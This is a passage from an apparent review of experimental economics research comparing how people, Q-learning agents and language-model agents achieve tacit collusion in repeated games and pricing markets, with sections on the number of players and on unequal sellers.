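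The drop from 38% to 8% at R = 32 and δ = 0.95 looks odd, since players are very patient there. But win-stay lose-shift is not an equilibrium in that setting, although Kasberger and colleagues describe it as one. A player who defects once gains 18 and loses only 7 in the one round of punishment that follows, so defecting is profitable at any discount factor. Agents that explore thoroughly have more chances to discover this, and 92% of them ended up always defecting.

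### How each side cooperates

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat, including variants with longer memory, accounted for 83% to 95% of human strategies in the four settings with δ at 0.90 or more and R at 40 or more. Kasberger and colleagues found no humans using win-stay lose-shift in those settings.

The standard algorithms used some tit-for-tat and almost no grim trigger. Besides win-stay lose-shift, many learned a strategy called win-shift lose-shift, which cooperates only after a round in which both players defected. Two agents that use it alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. With R at 48 and δ at 0.95, 64% of the agents learned it. Its spread explains why the algorithms cooperated slightly less at that discount factor than at 0.90.

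Win-shift lose-shift is never an equilibrium, because a partner can exploit the rounds in which it cooperates. It seems to arise much as spontaneous coupling does, when both agents happen to switch from defection to cooperation at about the same time. They keep the strategy if exploration ends before either finds a better one.

Whether agents keep the same training partner also affects how much they cooperate. In the main experiment, each agent was trained and tested with the same partner, whereas human participants got a new partner for every supergame. When Kasberger and colleagues randomly rematched the standard algorithms within groups of ten, as in their human sessions, cooperation stayed below 10% unless δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger. Training also took longer in these groups, so the change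 of partners may not account for the whole difference.

### Why the two studies disagree

Werner's two-firm market most closely matches the table's cell with R at 40 and a discount factor (δ) of 0.95. Werner also set δ at 0.95, and the market's patience threshold under grim trigger is 0.40, the same as in the prisoner's dilemma with R at 40. In both games, a single round of punishment is enough to deter defection if δ is at least 0.67. In the matching cell, humans cooperate 83% of the time, standard algorithms 55% and high-exploration algorithms 85%.

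Differences in exploration explain much of the disagreement about algorithms. Under the exploration schedule that Werner selected for two firms, each agent makes roughly 100 million random choices during training. These agents are comparable to the high-exploration version, which also did slightly better than humans in the matching prisoner's dilemma.

Humans probably did worse in the pricing game partly because they had more actions to choose from. Two people who want to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma have only one way to do it, but in Werner's market they could aim for a price of 2, 3 or 4. Failed attempts to cooperate also count differently in the two measures. If one firm charges 4 and the other charges 1, buyers pay 1, and the round counts as fully competitive. In a prisoner's dilemma, one cooperator and one defector count as 50% cooperation.

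Experience is another reason. Werner's participants played three supergames, while those in the new prisoner's dilemma sessions played up to fifteen. In a later experiment with the same two-firm market, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), humans who set their own prices averaged 3.12 in their fifth supergame, up from 2.52 in the first but still well below the algorithms' 3.97. People also have a lifetime of practice at cooperating and reading others' intentions, as Kasberger and colleagues point out, while a Q-learning agent starts with none.

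Both studies let the algorithms keep the partner they had trained with. Judging by the rematching result, this is a large advantage, though it may be smaller in Werner's two-firm market, where the 100 best agents all learned the same strategy. Two of those agents that had trained separately should still be able to both charge 4. The three-firm agents would have more trouble because they learned one-off punishment sequences.

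Together, the two studies suggest that Q-learning agents can coordinate better than people when there are two players, future payoffs matter a great deal, the payoff from cooperating is high, and the agents have already explored extensively with the same partner. Outside those conditions, people usually do as well or better.

### Mixed markets

Putting one algorithm among human sellers can raise or lower prices, depending on how it responds to partial cooperation. In *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, Normann and Sternberg (2021) had 309 participants play in three-firm markets where each firm chose either a high or a low price. In some markets an algorithm set one firm's price, and a participant who made no decisions received that firm's profits. The algorithm used a version of tit-for-tat. It started with the high price, then chose the high price again if both rivals had just done so, the low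 price if neither had, and either price with 50% probability if only one had.

Some participants knew whether their market included an algorithm, and others knew only that there was a 50% chance. In the middle rounds of the third supergame, firms chose the high price at these rates:

| What participants knew | Three humans | Two humans and an algorithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether an algorithm was present | 28% | 38% |
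| Only that there was a 50% chance | 22% | 51% |

Over all three supergames, the algorithm's effect was statistically significant only among participants who didn't know whether one was present. Knowing whether an algorithm was present had no significant effect in itself. Still, participants seemed to expect algorithms to be less cooperative than humans. When Normann and Sternberg asked participants who hadn't been told how likely it was that an algorithm had been present, those in all-human markets gave an average of 58%, and those who had faced one gave 46%.

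Werner got the opposite result by adding a win-stay lose-shift algorithm to a market with two humans. The average price over all supergames was 1.32, compared with 1.86 in markets with three humans, although the difference was borderline significant. Whenever the firms' prices differ, this algorithm charges 1 until all three firms have charged 1 in the same round. It then goes back to 4, and both humans have to raise their prices to 4 in the same round as the algorithm. Tit-for-tat is easier to coordinate with, because when one human raises the price, the algorithm has an even chance of following.

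In Werner's experiment, the average price in markets with one human and one algorithm was 2.61, about the same as the 2.48 between two humans. By the third supergame, an estimated 61% of the people facing the algorithm cooperated with it consistently. Another 29% undercut it whenever it charged 4 and then charged 1 to make it cooperate again. In a two-firm market, this strategy earns an average of 105 per round, less than the 120 from steady cooperation. Against two such algorithms in a three-firm market, it earns 100, more than the 80 from steady cooperation, but still only 29% used it.

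### Letting people hand over their pricing

In practice, managers decide whether to use a pricing algorithm and whether to follow its advice. Normann and colleagues studied both decisions with 300 people, using Werner's two-firm market and the same win-stay lose-shift algorithm. One group set prices themselves. A second could hand over pricing to the algorithm for a whole supergame, and a third could receive price recommendations and override them. The second and third groups knew that the algorithm aimed to maximise their long-run profit, saw its past performance, and practised against it.

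| Average market price | 1st supergame | 5th supergame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No algorithm available | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation available | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations available | 2.09 | 2.22 |

Full delegation raised prices at first, but by the fifth supergame both groups with access to the algorithm had lower prices than the group without it. When both firms delegated, they always charged 4, but after the first supergame both delegated in only about a quarter of the markets. In about half, only one firm delegated.

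In more than a third of these mixed markets, the human repeatedly undercut the algorithm and then reset it. The delegating firm earned about 21 per round in those markets, compared with 90 in the other mixed markets. On average, delegating was still more profitable whatever the other firm did. But people who had lost money to an undercutter had reason to regret delegating, and delegation became less common over time.

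The undercutters also earned less than they would have by cooperating. They had practised against the algorithm and seen its record, so Normann and colleagues think these participants cared about beating their opponent as well as about their own profit. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't measure that motive separately.

Recommendations failed in a different way, because participants often did not follow them. When the algorithm advised charging 1 as a punishment, participants charged more in 32% to 43% of cases. They may have meant to restore cooperation, but the algorithm would recommend 4 again only after both firms had charged 1 in the same round, so charging more prolonged the punishment. When the algorithm recommended 4, participants followed the advice only 50% to 79% of the time.

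### Language models in the same games

LLM agents don't need thousands of rounds of training before they can play, which removes one of the main differences between Q-learning agents and people. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people and language models design pricing rules on the same dashboard, modelled on the tools online sellers use. Each rule consisted of a starting price and instructions for what to do after winning or losing a sale, such as "match the other seller" or "go one lower". Two rules then competed for 50 rounds, during which the designers could not change them.

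Models that reason at length before answering reached substantially higher prices than people did, while models that don't reached low prices. The reasoning models often chose tit-for-tat rules, and the others more often chose to undercut. Because people and models both commit to a complete strategy in advance, the experiment tests how well they plan and can't show how they would adapt to a rival during play.

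Tacit coordination sometimes requires players to do different things, and having agents that think alike can then hurt. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had commuters choose repeatedly between two identical roads. A road takes 20 minutes when it is empty and 100 when everyone uses it, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each commuter remembered their own recent trips, and in most versions all of them received the same daily traffic message.

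Fifty copies of a small GPT model averaged 64 minutes when the message named the road that had been less crowded the day before. When the message also warned that many drivers were expected to switch to that road, the average rose to 95 minutes, because about 96% of the agents stayed on the other road to avoid a crowd that never came. An agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes if it alone had switched, yet the pattern lasted for all 100 rounds. The warning pushed Claude and Gemini models in the same direction, but they didn't get stuck on one road, and neither did the GPT model with its reasoning mode on.

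Groups of 20 humans given the same message and warning stayed close to an even split. In mixed groups of people and GPT agents, the split became more uneven as the proportion of agents grew, and people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 humans, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the humans' averaged 44.

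## Number of players

When a third firm joined Werner's market, prices fell among experienced humans and fell much further among Q-learning agents. Experiments with people show a similar effect in many kinds of market. They also help explain the effect, which is useful because training can remove some of its causes but not others.

### Markets with two, three and four people

Much of the evidence comes from Cournot markets, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Firms collude by producing less than they would if each considered only its own profit. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) reports Cournot experiments with two to five firms and reviews earlier ones. Collusion sometimes occurred with two firms but usually not with four.

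The evidence on three firms was less clear. *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined the earlier results in a meta-analysis and reported two new experiments with 368 participants. Collusion declined from two firms to three and again from three to four, whether firms chose prices or quantities and whether or not they were identical.

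*From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) tested whether four people could learn to collude if they had more time, using Cournot markets that lasted 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. Participants stayed in the same group throughout and saw everyone's output and profit after each round. Three of the six two-firm markets settled at the output that maximised joint profit. None of the six four-firm markets did, although one came close around round 800 before output rose again.

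Over the last 400 rounds, the average price in the four-firm markets was about 12. It would have been about 21 if each firm had maximised its own profit given the others' output. One explanation is that people copied whoever was earning the most. All firms sell at the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the firm that produces the most earns the most, and copying it pushes the price down. Output in the four-firm markets stopped falling after about 600 rounds, so more rounds would probably not have raised the price.

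### What changes when people can talk

In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) studied markets with up to eight firms. Each firm chose a price from 0 to 100, and 300 simulated buyers all bought from the cheapest. Production cost nothing, so competitive prices were close to 0. Most groups first played without communicating, then again with one minute of typed chat before every round.

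| Firms | Average selling price without talking | Average selling price with talking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Talking raised prices in groups of every size, but it helped groups of four the most. Groups of two already did fairly well without talking. Larger groups had more to gain but found it harder to keep prices high, even when they could talk. When a group of eight reached a price of 100, it stayed there in the next round 78% of the time, compared with 95% for groups of four.

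People in the larger groups still tried to cooperate when they couldn't talk. With eight firms, the average asking price was about 29, but buyers paid only about 1. Some participants kept raising their prices, hoping others would follow, but one low price was enough to defeat the attempt.

Fonseca and Normann also had six groups of four talk first and then play in silence. These groups still charged an average of 67 after the chat ended, although their prices fell over time. Groups of four that never talked averaged about 3 in their first phase and 6 in their second, so practice doesn't explain the difference. Four people can therefore keep prices high without talking once they have agreed to, but they rarely reach that agreement in silence.

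### A larger gain from cheating

As in Werner's market, adding firms makes cheating more tempting. Suppose n firms share a total profit of M while they all charge the high price, so each earns M/n. A firm that slightly undercuts the others gets almost all of M for one round, and earns nothing once they punish it. Putting these values into the formula for the patience threshold gives:

δ ≥ (M − M/n)/(M − 0) = (n − 1)/n

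The threshold is 0.50 with two firms, 0.75 with four, 0.83 with six and 0.875 with eight. After round 20, Fonseca and Normann continued the game with probability 5/6, or about 0.83. By this calculation, four firms had enough reason to collude, but eight did not.

The results don't follow this division. Four firms were patient enough to collude but almost never did so in silence. Eight firms that could talk kept prices far above the competitive level, even though they were not patient enough. Their average price fell over time but was still about 39 in the last five rounds. The larger gain from cheating is therefore only part of the reason groups fail.

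### More players to trust

A larger group also requires more confidence in each of the other players. In the prisoner's dilemma with R at 40 and δ at 0.75, the critical belief was 0.27. Suppose there are N players, and cooperation succeeds only if all of them cooperate. The payoffs are unchanged, and a cooperator gets the same low payoff if anyone defects as when a single partner does. To cooperate, a player must still see at least a 0.27 probability that all the others will cooperate.

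If the others decide independently and each cooperates with probability p, the chance that all N − 1 of them cooperate is p multiplied by itself N − 1 times. The required belief about each player is therefore:

p = 0.27^(1/(N − 1))

With three players this is the square root of 0.27, or 0.52. With five players it is the fourth root, or 0.72.

If the others' choices are perfectly correlated, either all of them cooperate or none do. The chance that they all cooperate is then p, so the required belief stays at 0.27 however many players there are.

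Vespa and colleagues, whom Marta Boczoń joined for the published version of their paper, derive both cases and also consider a mixture. With probability σ the others all make the same choice, and otherwise they choose independently. Cooperation then pays if:

σp + (1 − σ)p^(N − 1) ≥ 0.27

The table gives the required belief about each of the other players.

| Players | Independent choices | Half correlated (σ = 0.5) | Perfectly correlated |
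| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

When choices are partly correlated, with σ at 0.5, the required belief never rises above about 0.54, even in a group of thousands, because 0.5 × 0.54 is already 0.27. The required belief keeps rising towards 1 as the group grows if choices are independent.

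### Testing the two models on people

Vespa and colleagues tested the independent and correlated models with 252 students, who each played 20 repeated games with a continuation probability of 0.75. Everyone earned $20 if all players cooperated and $11 if all defected. In the high-temptation version, a player earned $29 by defecting while all the others cooperated, and $2 by cooperating while anyone else defected. In the low-temptation version, these payoffs were $21 and $10. After each round, players learned only whether all the others had cooperated.

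The researchers chose the payoffs and group sizes so that the two models make different predictions:

| | 2 players, high temptation | 4 players, high temptation | 4 players, low temptation | 10 players, low temptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required belief if independent | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Required belief if correlated | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cooperation in first round | 50% | 3.5% | 79% | 36% |
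| Cooperation in later rounds | 45% | 0.6% | 41% | 18% |

At high temptation, cooperation almost disappeared when the number of players rose from two to four. Across 1,145 rounds of the four-player version, a group achieved full cooperation only once. If people had expected the others to act as one, adding players should have made no difference.

The independent model did much better. It predicts that two players at high temptation will cooperate about as often as four players at low temptation, and in later rounds they did. It was less accurate for first rounds, when the groups of four cooperated much more often than the pairs. Players gave up little by cooperating at low temptation, so more of them were willing to try it, but a group succeeded only if everyone cooperated.

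Vespa and colleagues then estimated the amount of correlation, σ, that would best explain the choices, and found 0.09 for first rounds and 0.03 for later ones. Even a σ of 0.09 lowers the required belief in the five-player example only from 0.72 to 0.69. Some of this apparent correlation may be generosity, since more people cooperated unconditionally when doing so reduced their payoff only slightly.

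Cooperation in smaller groups didn't carry over to larger ones for long. When Vespa and colleagues moved players from groups of two to groups of four at high temptation, first-round cooperation was about 60% in the first larger game but fell to 17% by the tenth. When they moved other players from groups of four to groups of two, cooperation immediately rose from 18% to 60%.

In another version, success required cooperation from only two of the four players, yet people cooperated less than they did in pairs. They now had to settle who would cooperate, and everyone preferred to benefit without cooperating. Talking helped much more, as free-form messages made cooperation common in the four-player game at high temptation.

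### When one defector matters less

The effect of the number of players is hard to isolate because adding firms to an ordinary market also changes the payoffs. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, tried to separate the number of firms from the payoffs with 360 participants. They measured the incentive to collude by dividing the gain from collusion by the extra gain from cheating on it. In their standard markets, this ratio was 0.89 with two firms and 0.64 with four, so the larger group had a weaker incentive to collude.

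Hanaki and Masiliūnas divided average output by the level at which no firm could gain by changing its own output. A ratio below 1 indicates some collusion. In their adjusted markets, a firm's profit depended on the average output of its rivals instead of the total, which kept the ratio at 0.64 with two, three or four firms.

| Firms | Standard markets | Adjusted markets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
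| 3 | not tested | 0.99 |
| 4 | 1.30 | 1.00 |

The effect of the number of firms disappeared in the adjusted markets. Hanaki and Masiliūnas conclude that the effect in earlier experiments came from differences in incentives, or in how much certain options stood out. In a standard four-firm market, for example, the collusive output is 10, which people may choose because it is a round number. The researchers relabelled the options in the adjusted markets to avoid this problem. Reversing the order of the labels affected output more than changing the number of firms did, largely because the option labelled 10 remained popular.

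This is weaker evidence against an effect of the number of firms than it appears. Even two firms hardly colluded in the adjusted markets, so there was little collusion for additional firms to reduce. Individual firms also chose outputs near the collusive level more often in smaller markets, in 5.8 of 20 rounds with two firms and 3.0 with four. Very competitive choices were also more varied in smaller markets, which is why the averages were so similar.

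The payoffs may also explain why the result differs from Vespa and colleagues' result. When profits depend on the rivals' average output, one uncooperative firm among three does less damage than a sole uncooperative rival would. In the game that Vespa and colleagues used, one defector ruins cooperation for everyone, and increasing the number of players from two to four cut cooperation sharply even though the payoffs stayed the same. The number of players itself therefore seems to matter most when a single player can spoil the outcome.

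### Three and four Q-learning agents

A larger group creates a similar problem for Q-learning agents during training, even though they have no beliefs about their rivals. Suppose every agent is still picking at random between a high and a low price. When one agent tries the high price, a single rival matches it half the time. Two rivals both match it a quarter of the time, and four rivals all match it one time in sixteen. An agent in a larger group therefore gets fewer chances to learn what it earns when everyone sets a high price.

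The agents also have much more to learn. An agent needs 3,375 estimates against one rival, 50,625 against two and 759,375 against three, because it must consider every combination of the firms' last prices.

Despite this, Calvano and colleagues found that substantial collusion survived with three and four firms, although it weakened as the number of firms grew. Four people in a laboratory market usually don't manage this. The agents had an advantage in this comparison because they trained with the same rivals for hundreds of thousands of rounds.

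The market rules probably helped as well. In Calvano and colleagues' market, buyers don't regard the products as identical, so a firm that keeps its price high still makes some sales when a rival undercuts it. The firm with the lowest price gets all the business in Werner's market, where a third firm had a large effect, and in Sadoune and colleagues' procurement model, where agents mostly failed to coordinate.

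### Two to five language models

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) tested LLM agents in the same kind of market. Each seller was a copy of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Before each round, the prompt gave the agent its production cost, a discount factor of 0.95 and the instruction to maximise its discounted profit. It also included up to 100 rounds of prices and the agent's own sales, profits and latest pricing plan. The agents did not know the demand formula and could not send messages.

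Keppo and colleagues ran ten markets of each size. They counted the sellers' prices as settled once they had all stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds, and stopped each run at that point or after 1,000 rounds.

| Sellers | Average rounds until prices settled | Average price | Above 1.47 | Above competitive price for that number of sellers | Index of collusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
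| 2 | 195 | 1.80 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 208 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 542 | 1.63 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | never settled | 1.51 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

The paper reports each price as a percentage above 1.47, the competitive price with two sellers. But the competitive price falls as sellers join. The demand formula implies about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. The price that maximises joint profit rises from 1.92 with two sellers to about 2.10 with five. The last two columns use these benchmarks, which the paper does not report.

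Prices with five sellers were only 3% above the two-seller benchmark, but this correction puts them about 15% above the competitive level for a five-seller market. The 15% figure is conservative, because for unsettled markets Keppo and colleagues recorded the lowest price in the last round instead of the average. Neither figure establishes collusion, because these prices never settled and the researchers didn't test whether the agents would punish a price cut.

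Three sellers charged the price that maximises their joint profit, but this may be partly a coincidence. That price is exactly 2.00, a round number that could attract language models for the same reason it attracts people. For two sellers, the best joint price was 1.92, which is not a round number. Testing a market with slightly different costs would show whether three sellers coordinate better than two.

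The time prices took to settle is harder to interpret, because keeping five prices within 5% of one another is more difficult than keeping two that close, whatever the sellers are trying to do. Agreement on a price isn't necessarily collusion either. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of agents to care only about current profit, the agents' prices also settled, but at 1.47.

Keppo and colleagues think the larger groups did worse because of strategic uncertainty. Agents in the three-seller markets wrote about staying in line with the others' prices, while those in the five-seller markets wrote more about being undercut. This fits the explanation, but a model's written reasoning is not a reliable account of what determines its choices. Impatience can't explain the result, because the agents' prompts set the discount factor at 0.95, and the harshest threat could sustain the best joint price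 in this market at any discount factor above about 0.39 with two sellers and 0.62 with five.

### How far learning moves the barrier

Learning agents seem able to collude in larger groups than people can, though group size still limits them. Q-learning agents and language models both kept prices well above the competitive level with four sellers, where people who can't communicate usually fail. But both sustained high prices less successfully with four sellers than with three. The group size at which collusion breaks down depends on the market, and the evidence for language models comes from ten runs per group size with one fairly small model.

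Designers set the agents' discount factor, so impatience need not prevent collusion. With a discount factor of 0.95, up to twenty firms could collude under the (n − 1)/n threshold. The agents must still settle on the same plan, but long training with the same partners gives them more opportunities to do this than people have in a laboratory session.

Adding a fourth and fifth seller weakened collusion in Keppo and colleagues' markets, even though the sellers were copies of one model, whose choices could be highly correlated in a way that might help them coordinate. Copies can still act differently because a model's answers vary randomly and the sellers have different sales records. Correlation also affects an agent's reasoning only if the agent expects it, and Keppo and colleagues list nothing in the prompts from which a seller could learn that its rivals were copies.

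Group size could matter much less for agents that do expect their copies to act alike. Researchers have already run swarms of up to 128 copies of a model. In the dilemma with a critical belief of 0.27, each member of a 128-copy swarm would need a belief of 0.99 about each of the others if their choices were independent, but only 0.54 if the choices were half correlated.

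## Unequal players

Most of the experiments so far gave every player the same costs, payoffs and information. When players differ, people who can't talk find it harder to coordinate, for two reasons.

When sellers differ, there may no longer be an obvious way to share the gains from coordination. Two identical sellers can charge the same price and split both sales and profits equally. If one has lower costs, it earns more from the same sales, and equalizing profits would mean dividing sales unequally. The sellers then have to settle on a way of sharing as well as a price.

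The other is that one player may have more to gain from cheating, or less to lose from punishment. In Werner's two-firm market, each firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.40 to keep charging 4 when they share the 60 buyers equally. If one firm got only 20 of them, it would earn 80 per round by cooperating, 180 by undercutting and 30 under punishment, so its threshold would rise to (180 − 80)/(180 − 30) = 0.67. The other firm's threshold would fall to 0.13, but collusion lasts only if both firms are patient enough. *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric* similarly argues that when firms differ in size, a successful cartel has to set shares that keep every firm from defecting, and that these shares can be disproportionate and therefore hard to agree on and enforce.

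### Unequal sellers in the laboratory

Sellers can fail to coordinate just because they have no obvious equal split, even when both have equally good reasons to collude. *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion* (Harrington, Hernan Gonzalez and Kujal, 2016) reports experimental markets with 242 students, most of them in pairs that stayed together for at least 40 rounds. Each seller could make some units at a cost of 10 and the rest at a cost of 54. In the equal pairs, both sellers had 12 low-cost units. In the unequal pairs, one had 18 and the other 6. In both kinds of pair, the competitive price was 54 or 55 and the price that maximised joint profit was 102.

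The 12 extra cheap units were worth 528 per round to the low-cost seller, whether prices were high or low. If both sellers charged 102 and split the sales, the low-cost seller earned 1,944 and the other earned 1,416, each 1,152 more than at a price of 54. Either seller could gain 1,151 by cutting its price to 101 for one round. Under the harshest threat, both therefore needed a discount factor of about 0.50 to keep the price at 102.

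Some pairs could not communicate, some could announce a non-binding price before each round, and some could chat for a minute. The table covers rounds 21 to 40.

| | Average price, equal sellers | Average price, unequal sellers | Rounds at the same high price, equal sellers | Rounds at the same high price, unequal sellers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No communication | 69.5 | 63.0 | 3.5 of 20 | 1.8 of 20 |
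| Price announcements | 79.5 | 70.6 | 9.0 of 20 | 2.9 of 20 |
| Chat | 98.9 | 99.5 | 18.3 of 20 | 11.0 of 20 |

Without communication, the index of collusion was about 0.31 for equal pairs and 0.17 for unequal ones. The difference was not statistically significant, and there were only 12 or 13 pairs of each kind.

Price announcements raised prices for both equal and unequal pairs of sellers, but only equal pairs used them to coordinate. Five of the 12 equal pairs settled on identical high prices, while no unequal pair reached high and stable profits. Harrington and colleagues point out that an announced price can't convey how to divide the sales. For both sellers to earn the same profit at a price of 102, the low-cost seller would have to sell about 19 units and leave 29 to the other.

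Chat removed the difference in prices. One unequal pair agreed on different prices and a sales limit that gave both sellers 1,440 per round, and another pair took turns selling at 102. But seven of the 12 pairs charged the same price, close to 102. They could have done that without talking, so chat probably helped mainly by assuring each seller that the other would accept the arrangement.

Horstmann and colleagues found that the number of firms affects tacit collusion even when the firms are unequal. Regulators also seem to have concluded that both number and inequality matter. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, by Davies and Olczak, examined European merger cases and found that the European Commission's model of tacit collusion apparently fits only markets with two fairly equal firms.

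### A difference of ten cents

Even a very small inequality can disrupt a simple matching game. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs of people to choose between two options, X and Y, without communicating, and paid them only if they chose the same one. According to *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020), when both players would earn $5 from either match, 76% chose X, so two players drawn at random would match 64% of the time.

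In the unequal versions, matching on X gave one player $5 and the other a larger amount, from $5.10 to $10, and matching on Y swapped the payoffs.

| Larger payoff | Share choosing X | Expected rate of matching |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5.00 (equal) | 76% | 64% |
| $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $6.00 | 48% | 46% |
| $10.00 | 48% | 47% |

Players tossing coins would have matched 50% of the time, so an extra ten cents for one player made people do worse than chance. When the larger payoff was $6 or $10, most players chose the option that paid them more. At $5.10, the players who would earn more from X chose it less often than the others did.

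Crawford and colleagues think this pattern is evidence of level-k thinking, in which each player guesses the other's first impulse and responds to it. If both expect the other to try for the extra ten cents, each chooses the option that pays the other more, and they fail to match. The label X was as visible as before, but the payoffs now drew some of the players' attention away from it.

### What fairness adds

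People also care how their earnings compare with other people's. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. According to Isoni and colleagues, offers often average 40% to 50% of the sum, and responders often reject offers below 20%. An equal split may be popular because it stands out, because people dislike inequality, or because they would feel guilty about taking more.

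Fairness helps people coordinate when there is only one fair answer. Isoni and colleagues describe a 1992 experiment by Mehta and co-authors in which two players held four aces between them, which were worth £10 as a set and nothing separately. Each player named a share, and they were paid only if their demands totalled £10 or less. When both held two aces, 95% of players asked for £5. When one held three and the other held one, about half of the players in each position still asked for £5. A third of those with one ace asked for £2.50, but only 12% of those with three asked for the matching £7.50.

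More information can give players a second fair way to split. In a 1979 experiment by Roth and Malouf, also in the review, pairs bargained over 100 points, each worth a 1% chance of winning the player's own prize. Players who knew only their own prize usually split the points equally. When both players knew the value of both prizes, they often chose a split that gave them equal expected winnings.

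None of this applies to a Q-learning agent. The agent responds to a rival's price, but the only payoff in its update rule is its own. If an arrangement earns the agent 10 and its rival 100, the agent will keep to it as long as it hasn't found anything that earns it more.

### Q-learning agents with unequal costs

Calvano and colleagues kept one firm's unit cost at 1 and lowered the other's in steps.

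| Low-cost firm's unit cost | Its market share under competition | Average profit gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 50% | 85% |
| 0.75 | 59% | 81% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 76% |
| 0.25 | 72% | 71% |

Even when one firm's costs were a quarter of the other's, the agents kept most of the profit gain. Unequal demand for the firms' products had similar effects. These firms were much more unequal than those in the experiment by Harrington and colleagues, where unequal pairs failed to coordinate despite announcements. The markets differ too much to compare exactly, but unequal payoffs seem to hinder coordination much less among these agents than among people.

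The high-cost firm benefited more from collusion, relative to what it would have earned under competition. With costs of 1 and 0.25, its profit grew by a factor 44% larger than the low-cost firm's. Each agent considers only its own profit, so generosity can't explain this. To maximise joint profit, the low-cost firm would have to take over much of the high-cost firm's business. The high-cost firm could then earn less than it would under competition, which would leave it no reason to cooperate.

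Calvano and colleagues therefore argue that unequal costs don't make it harder for the agents to coordinate, but do lead them to an arrangement that earns less than the highest joint profit. This is plausible because the agents only have to adjust to each other until neither changes its strategy. They don't have to agree on a fair division, whereas people may reject a division they consider unfair.

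### A patient seller and a short-sighted one

Keppo and colleagues tested other kinds of inequality in their markets with LLM agents. Two patient sellers had charged 22% more than the competitive price of 1.47. When the prompt told one of them to care only about current profit, that gap fell to 10%.

In theory, a seller with a discount factor of 0 can't collude, because no future punishment matters to it. But a patient seller can raise prices without threatening punishment. According to the demand formula, if the patient seller charges 1.64, its short-sighted rival earns most by charging about 1.55. The patient seller then earns about 6% more than if both charged the competitive price of 1.47, and no other price would earn it more. The average of the two sellers' prices is then 8% above the competitive level.

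In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient seller settled at a price of about 1.65 and the short-sighted one at about 1.60. Most of the remaining price increase may therefore come from one seller leading and the other following out of immediate self-interest. By the same formula, the short-sighted seller earned about 13% more than the patient one.

In the human experiments described here, both players had the same chance of another round, so the results can't show whether people respond to unequal patience the same way.

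### One seller who can't see the other's prices

Unequal information weakens punishment, because a seller can't punish a price cut it doesn't notice. Suppose a seller's rival detects a cut with probability ρ. Keppo and colleagues show that the seller's patience threshold becomes:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − P))

If the rival always notices, ρ is 1 and this is the ordinary threshold. For the best joint price in their market, the threshold rises from 0.39 when ρ is 1 to 0.56 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.86 when ρ is 0.1.

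In the experiment, one LLM seller saw both sellers' past prices and the other saw only its own prices, sales and profits. The price increase fell from 22% to 7%. The formula does not easily explain such a large drop. The sellers' discount factor was 0.95, so collusion should have remained possible unless the less informed seller missed about 97% of price cuts. That seller could also have inferred a cut from a fall in its own sales.

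The detailed run suggests that signalling failed before deterrence could matter. The less informed seller chose 1.60 in the second round and kept to it. Its rival tried 1.65, got no response, and later began undercutting, ending up at 1.55, close to the most profitable reply to 1.60. A price rise can't invite the other seller to follow if that seller can't see it. People who couldn't see a rival's prices would face the same problem, though this experiment didn't include human sellers.

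### A second model, and prices that were too high

Keppo and colleagues repeated these tests with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, with five runs per condition. Two patient sellers raised prices by 57%. Unequal patience reduced the increase to 36%, and unequal information reduced it to 42%. The researchers take this as confirmation that inequality weakens collusion.

But a 57% increase means a price of about 2.31, well above the best joint price of 1.92, and it drives away so many buyers that the sellers gain little. The demand formula gives the following estimates if both sellers charge the average price:

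| GPT-5-mini sellers | Average price | Index of collusion, calculated from profits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both patient, full information | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| Unequal information | 2.09 | 0.83 |
| Unequal patience | 2.00 | 0.96 |

Inequality made the customers better off and brought the sellers much closer to their highest joint profit, so these results can't show that unequal sellers coordinate less well. The equal sellers seem to have priced above the level that maximizes joint profit, and something about the unequal pairings kept prices lower.

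### Different learning methods

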